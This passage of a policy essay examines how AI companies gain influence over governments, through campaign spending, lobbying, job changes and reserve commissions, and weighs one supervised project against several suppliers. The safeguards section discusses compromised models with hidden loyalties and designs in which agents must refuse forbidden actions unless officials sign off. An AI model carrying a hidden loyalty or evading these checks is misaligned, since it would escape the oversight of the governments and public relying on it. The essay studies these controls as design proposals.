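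Backing likely winners can make a group look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC succeeded in about 92 percent of its races by winning all 74 in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Legislators may fear a group with such a record, although White thinks the November losses have weakened that fear. When a bill comes up, a legislator in a safe seat may also remember who paid for helpful advertisements.

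The industry's opponents had an impressive record too, since two populist groups targeted 11 candidates and all of them lost. Those groups may also have picked races already going their way. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim still thought the result made strong AI legislation much more likely.

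These results are evidence that voters can resist a well-funded campaign on an issue they have heard about. They are weak evidence about government contracts, which few voters follow. The renewal of a tax authority's AI contract would resemble a utility rate case much more than a Senate race, and Van Orden's study of electric utilities suggests that fairly small donations may benefit donors in rate cases. Outsiders would also need to know who was paying. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to the Intercept investigation, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

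### Lobbying, job changes and Army commissions

AI companies can also approach officials directly. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. American disclosure forms show a company's lobbying subjects and spending, but not exactly what it asked for or whether it succeeded. Some of this contact is useful. In its final AI clause, GSA adopted a limit on subcontractors' duties that Nvidia had argued for in public. Other companies and advocates could answer that argument, which they couldn't have done if Nvidia had made it in a private meeting.

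People also move between government and the companies that supply it. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI, a military contractor, before he became President Trump's science adviser in 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he left government. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

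An official who hopes to work for a lab may hesitate to cancel its contract. But governments also need people who understand AI, and a ban on hiring from the industry could leave them as dependent on suppliers' advice as HMRC was. Researchers can't tell which effect is stronger just from knowing that people move between government and labs. They would also need records of who took part in awarding each contract and whether those people later worked for the winner.

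Some connections run through political groups as well as jobs. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the directors of Innovation Council Action include executives at the venture capital firm of David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025. This is a reason to look for conflicts of interest, but it doesn't establish that Sacks directed the group or that anyone received a contract in return.

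In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company. The Army wanted their part-time advice on adopting new technology and let them keep their civilian jobs.

Two months later the Army signed its agreement with Palantir for up to $10 billion. The agreement consolidated existing contracts, and the Army had relied on Palantir long before Sankar joined. A part-time lieutenant colonel also has little formal authority over such a large purchase, though the timing looks bad. The commissions are better evidence of access than of influence over the purchase. The four executives can get to know Army officers and learn what they want, while a small competitor would have to wait for the official request for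 bids. The Army may gain some influence over the executives too, since reservists are subject to military discipline on duty.

### One supervised project or several suppliers

The natural remedy for the danger of one company's power is to use several, but a single closely supervised project might be safer in other ways. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to train the most advanced models. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects led by large technology companies or by individual countries.

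A single project could reduce racing between labs. If two labs each want six more months to test a model, each may release early for fear that the other will. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest labs said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A project with no domestic rival could take the six months, though it might still race against another country.

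A joint project would also give thieves fewer targets. Every lab that trains a frontier model has to protect its weights, and Belfield noted in 2024 that no company yet had strong enough security to stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. A joint project could train its models at a few heavily guarded sites, where inspectors would know what to watch. It could also pay for training runs that Belfield expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030.

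The proposal assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous computing power. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or other changes let smaller groups keep up. Open models are already close behind the leaders, so a single project could stay ahead only if it moved faster than everyone else or governments restricted its rivals' access to chips. If it did, whoever controlled it would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

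Using several suppliers gives a government some protection against hidden loyalties. Suppose each lab has a 2 percent chance of supplying a compromised model, independently of the others. A government with one supplier has a 2 percent chance that all its AI is compromised. With three, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to almost 6 percent, but the chance that two or more are falls to about 0.1 percent. If important actions need the approval of two labs' models, one compromised model can't carry them out alone. But labs that share a platform, a cloud company or training data are not fully independent, so the real benefit would be smaller.

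Having several suppliers does much less to restrain the government itself. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, the department cleared eight other companies for its classified networks. None of the eight can easily dictate terms to the military, but a refusal by one also matters less, because officials can give its work to the others. Competition for government business could even favor the lab that objects least to how the government uses its AI.

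A single project could do better at preventing officials from using AI to escape the law if its charter required Congress or allied governments to approve certain uses. It would do worse if it answered only to the president, since no outside company would be left to refuse. The number of suppliers therefore matters most for supplier leverage and hidden loyalties, while officials' ability to use AI to escape the law depends more on who else has to agree.

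### Safeguards and their weak points

A government could start by dividing sensitive functions among suppliers. The lab that helps choose whom to investigate for tax fraud would not also supply the courts that hear the appeals. Officials and the people who check them especially need separate suppliers. If the legislature's auditors had their own AI contract, which ministers could not cancel, they could examine an agency's records with a model that the agency's supplier didn't control. This would cost more, and it would achieve little if all the models ran on one company's platform.

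Legal limits would address the compliant supplier more directly. A legislature could forbid certain uses and require agencies to build the prohibitions into their systems. For example, the benefits ministry's AI agent could be built so that it cannot stop payments to a whole district unless two named officials sign the order and an outside auditor receives a copy. Unlike a lab's own usage policy, the rule would apply to every supplier, and it would restore some of the friction that staff once provided.

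Broad rules would be harder to build in. A system told to refuse anything illegal would have to interpret the law, and the government's lawyers and the supplier might disagree about what is illegal. If the system handled a million requests a day and wrongly blocked 0.1 percent of them, officials would face 1,000 bad refusals daily. They would need a quick way to override the system, which a dishonest official could also use. A short list of forbidden actions, with outsiders notified of every override, seems more workable.

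Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an organization controls an AI system only if a specific person can spot a serious problem, contest the decision, and halt and undo what the system is doing. That person must also face consequences for failing to act. They regard a power to stop the system as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. An agency could test its power to stop by switching off its main AI supplier for a day each year.

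Publishing contracts would make secret bargains harder. The public needs to know how long a contract lasts, what uses it allows, and who can suspend the service, but it doesn't need a network diagram. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a sensible rule for decision records, that officials may classify a record's content but never its existence. Had this rule applied to contracts, Salvadorans would have known which agreements with Google existed, even if some terms stayed secret. Publication still wouldn't stop a government willing to defend a bad contract openly.

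Suppliers would have less leverage over a government that had its own engineers, computers and models. An agency with a modest system of its own could keep essential services running during a dispute with a supplier. But a state lab's staff would answer to officials, so the lab would not restrain those officials and could make their work easier. The staff would need protection from political dismissal, and the lab would need an auditor outside the government departments that used it.

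Constitutional ideas can help with that design. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose applying the separation of powers and federalism to AI. They treat some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, and want institutions that let each check the others. Treating the AI as a separate actor could distract from the people who train and instruct it, whose choices matter most in all three routes. Their more practical idea is to spread authority over AI among institutions that one leader can't control. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on existing liberal-democratic institutions. It would be difficult to apply in El Salvador, where the president's party controls the legislature and has replaced the constitutional judges.

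Legislators could also be required to approve the renewal of any contract that a vital service depends on. Congress has used deadlines this way for Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. In April 2024 it renewed the law for only two years. Congress had renewed it twice before, so requiring a vote doesn't mean legislators will refuse, but each vote gave critics a chance to demand changes. With AI contracts, the supplier could also lobby and donate before each vote.

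The timing of the vote would matter a great deal. A legislature that voted on a contract three months before it expired would face the choice British ministers faced with Palantir, between approving an extension and risking disruption in hospitals. If it voted two years before the contract expired, after seeing the results of a trial with another supplier, it could refuse without endangering the service.
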